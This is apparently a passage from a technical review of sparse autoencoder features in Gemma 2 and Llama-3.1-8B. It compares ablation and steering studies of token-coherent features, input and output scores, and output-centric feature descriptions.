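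One can construct a control direction without the SAE. For any cosine $c$, adding $c$ times the token's unit embedding to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times a random perpendicular unit vector gives a direction with that cosine to the embedding. Subtracting this direction, scaled by the feature's activation, would exactly match the feature's ablation in alignment and size, so it would show how much of the effect is geometric.

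### Larger effects on output tokens

Liu and Deng found much larger effects when they deleted token-coherent features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested up to 100 features in each of eight layers per model. They compared each feature with a control feature that had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, failed all three token tests, and was active at the same position in the same text. The median change in logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2, and 7.1 alters them by a factor of more than 1,000.

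The choice of token explains much of the difference from Cho and colleagues' results. Liu and Deng measure the logit that the decoder direction raises most under the logit lens, whereas Cho and colleagues measure the logit of the token whose input embedding is closest. In Llama these can be different tokens, and the two measurements follow opposite trends with depth:

| Llama-3.1-8B layer | Cho and colleagues, mean change | Liu and Deng, median size of change |
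|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.99 | 1.21 |
| 20 | −0.71 | 2.25 |
| 24 | −0.41 | 3.74 |
| 28 | −0.35 | 4.02 |
| 30 | −0.11 | 4.64 |

The choice of text also affects the results. Liu and Deng take the text that activates each feature most strongly and cut it off where the activation peaks, while Cho and colleagues average over all positions where the feature is active, including where it is only weakly active. Liu and Deng also exclude the features with the shortest decoder directions and ignore the sign of the change, so rises and falls can't cancel out. Liu and Deng's figures are therefore closer to a feature's maximum effect than to its usual effect.

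The controls have the same weakness as in the attention experiments: they match the length of the decoder direction but not the activation. Each control's effect is also measured on the token of the token-coherent feature it is matched to, not on its own token. The KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the feature avoids this second problem because it covers the whole vocabulary. Its median was 0.02 to 0.38 for token-coherent features and at most 0.005 for the controls. Deleting token-coherent features therefore changes the model's predictions as a whole, although their higher activations may explain some of the difference from the controls.

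### Detecting a token and promoting it

The difference between input and output tokens matters for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among its top 20 tokens under the logit lens. The output score measures how probable the best-ranked of those 20 tokens becomes when the feature is amplified while the model reads "In my experience,".

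In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features have both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores are typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third, which matches the division Liu and Deng found in Llama. Arad and colleagues use the unembedding to compute both scores, so the input score relies on Gemma's tied embeddings. A feature in an early Llama layer could detect a token perfectly and still have an input score close to zero.

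A layer 8 feature that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Even features with high input and output scores can behave like the "primary" feature. For example, amplifying one for "contact" makes the model write about "lenses".

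The ablation test of Cho and colleagues can miss effects like these. If amplifying the "primary" feature mainly raises the logit of "school", deleting the feature after the word "primary" may mainly lower the logit of "school", but the test measures the logit of "primary". Measuring the logits of words that usually follow a token would be a fairer test of features that detect it.

Choosing features by output score improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report. That figure compares their results with the scores published for SAEs in AxBench, a steering benchmark. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 (1.9 times) in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 (1.2 times) in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the benchmark.

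Descriptions based on a feature's activating text have a similar limitation. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick out which of three sets of texts came from amplifying the described feature. For residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the language model was right 49 per cent of the time with descriptions based on activating text and 56 per cent with descriptions based on the logit lens (guessing would give 33 per cent). Combining both kinds of information worked best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed tests of both input and output, and only 41 pairs were similar.

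The tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses can still help to find what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from these tokens for features with no known activating text. They activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features, often with a single token after the start-of-text marker. However, they tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and activations so early in a text can be unusual.

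More recent work also finds that activation statistics are a poor guide to steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores aren't the most effective for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features with many similar decoder directions tend to need less amplification to make a model refuse requests.

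A feature with a strong effect on the output may still have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues deleted the same features in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the changes across all logits. Each deletion subtracts the same direction from the residual stream, but the later layers process it differently depending on the surrounding text. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. Features involved in recalling a city's country had more regular effects than those involved in copying or following rules in the prompt, but even the recall features' effects usually varied along several directions. A feature that looks promising when steered on one neutral prompt, such as "In my experience,", may therefore have a different effect in the texts where someone wants to use it.
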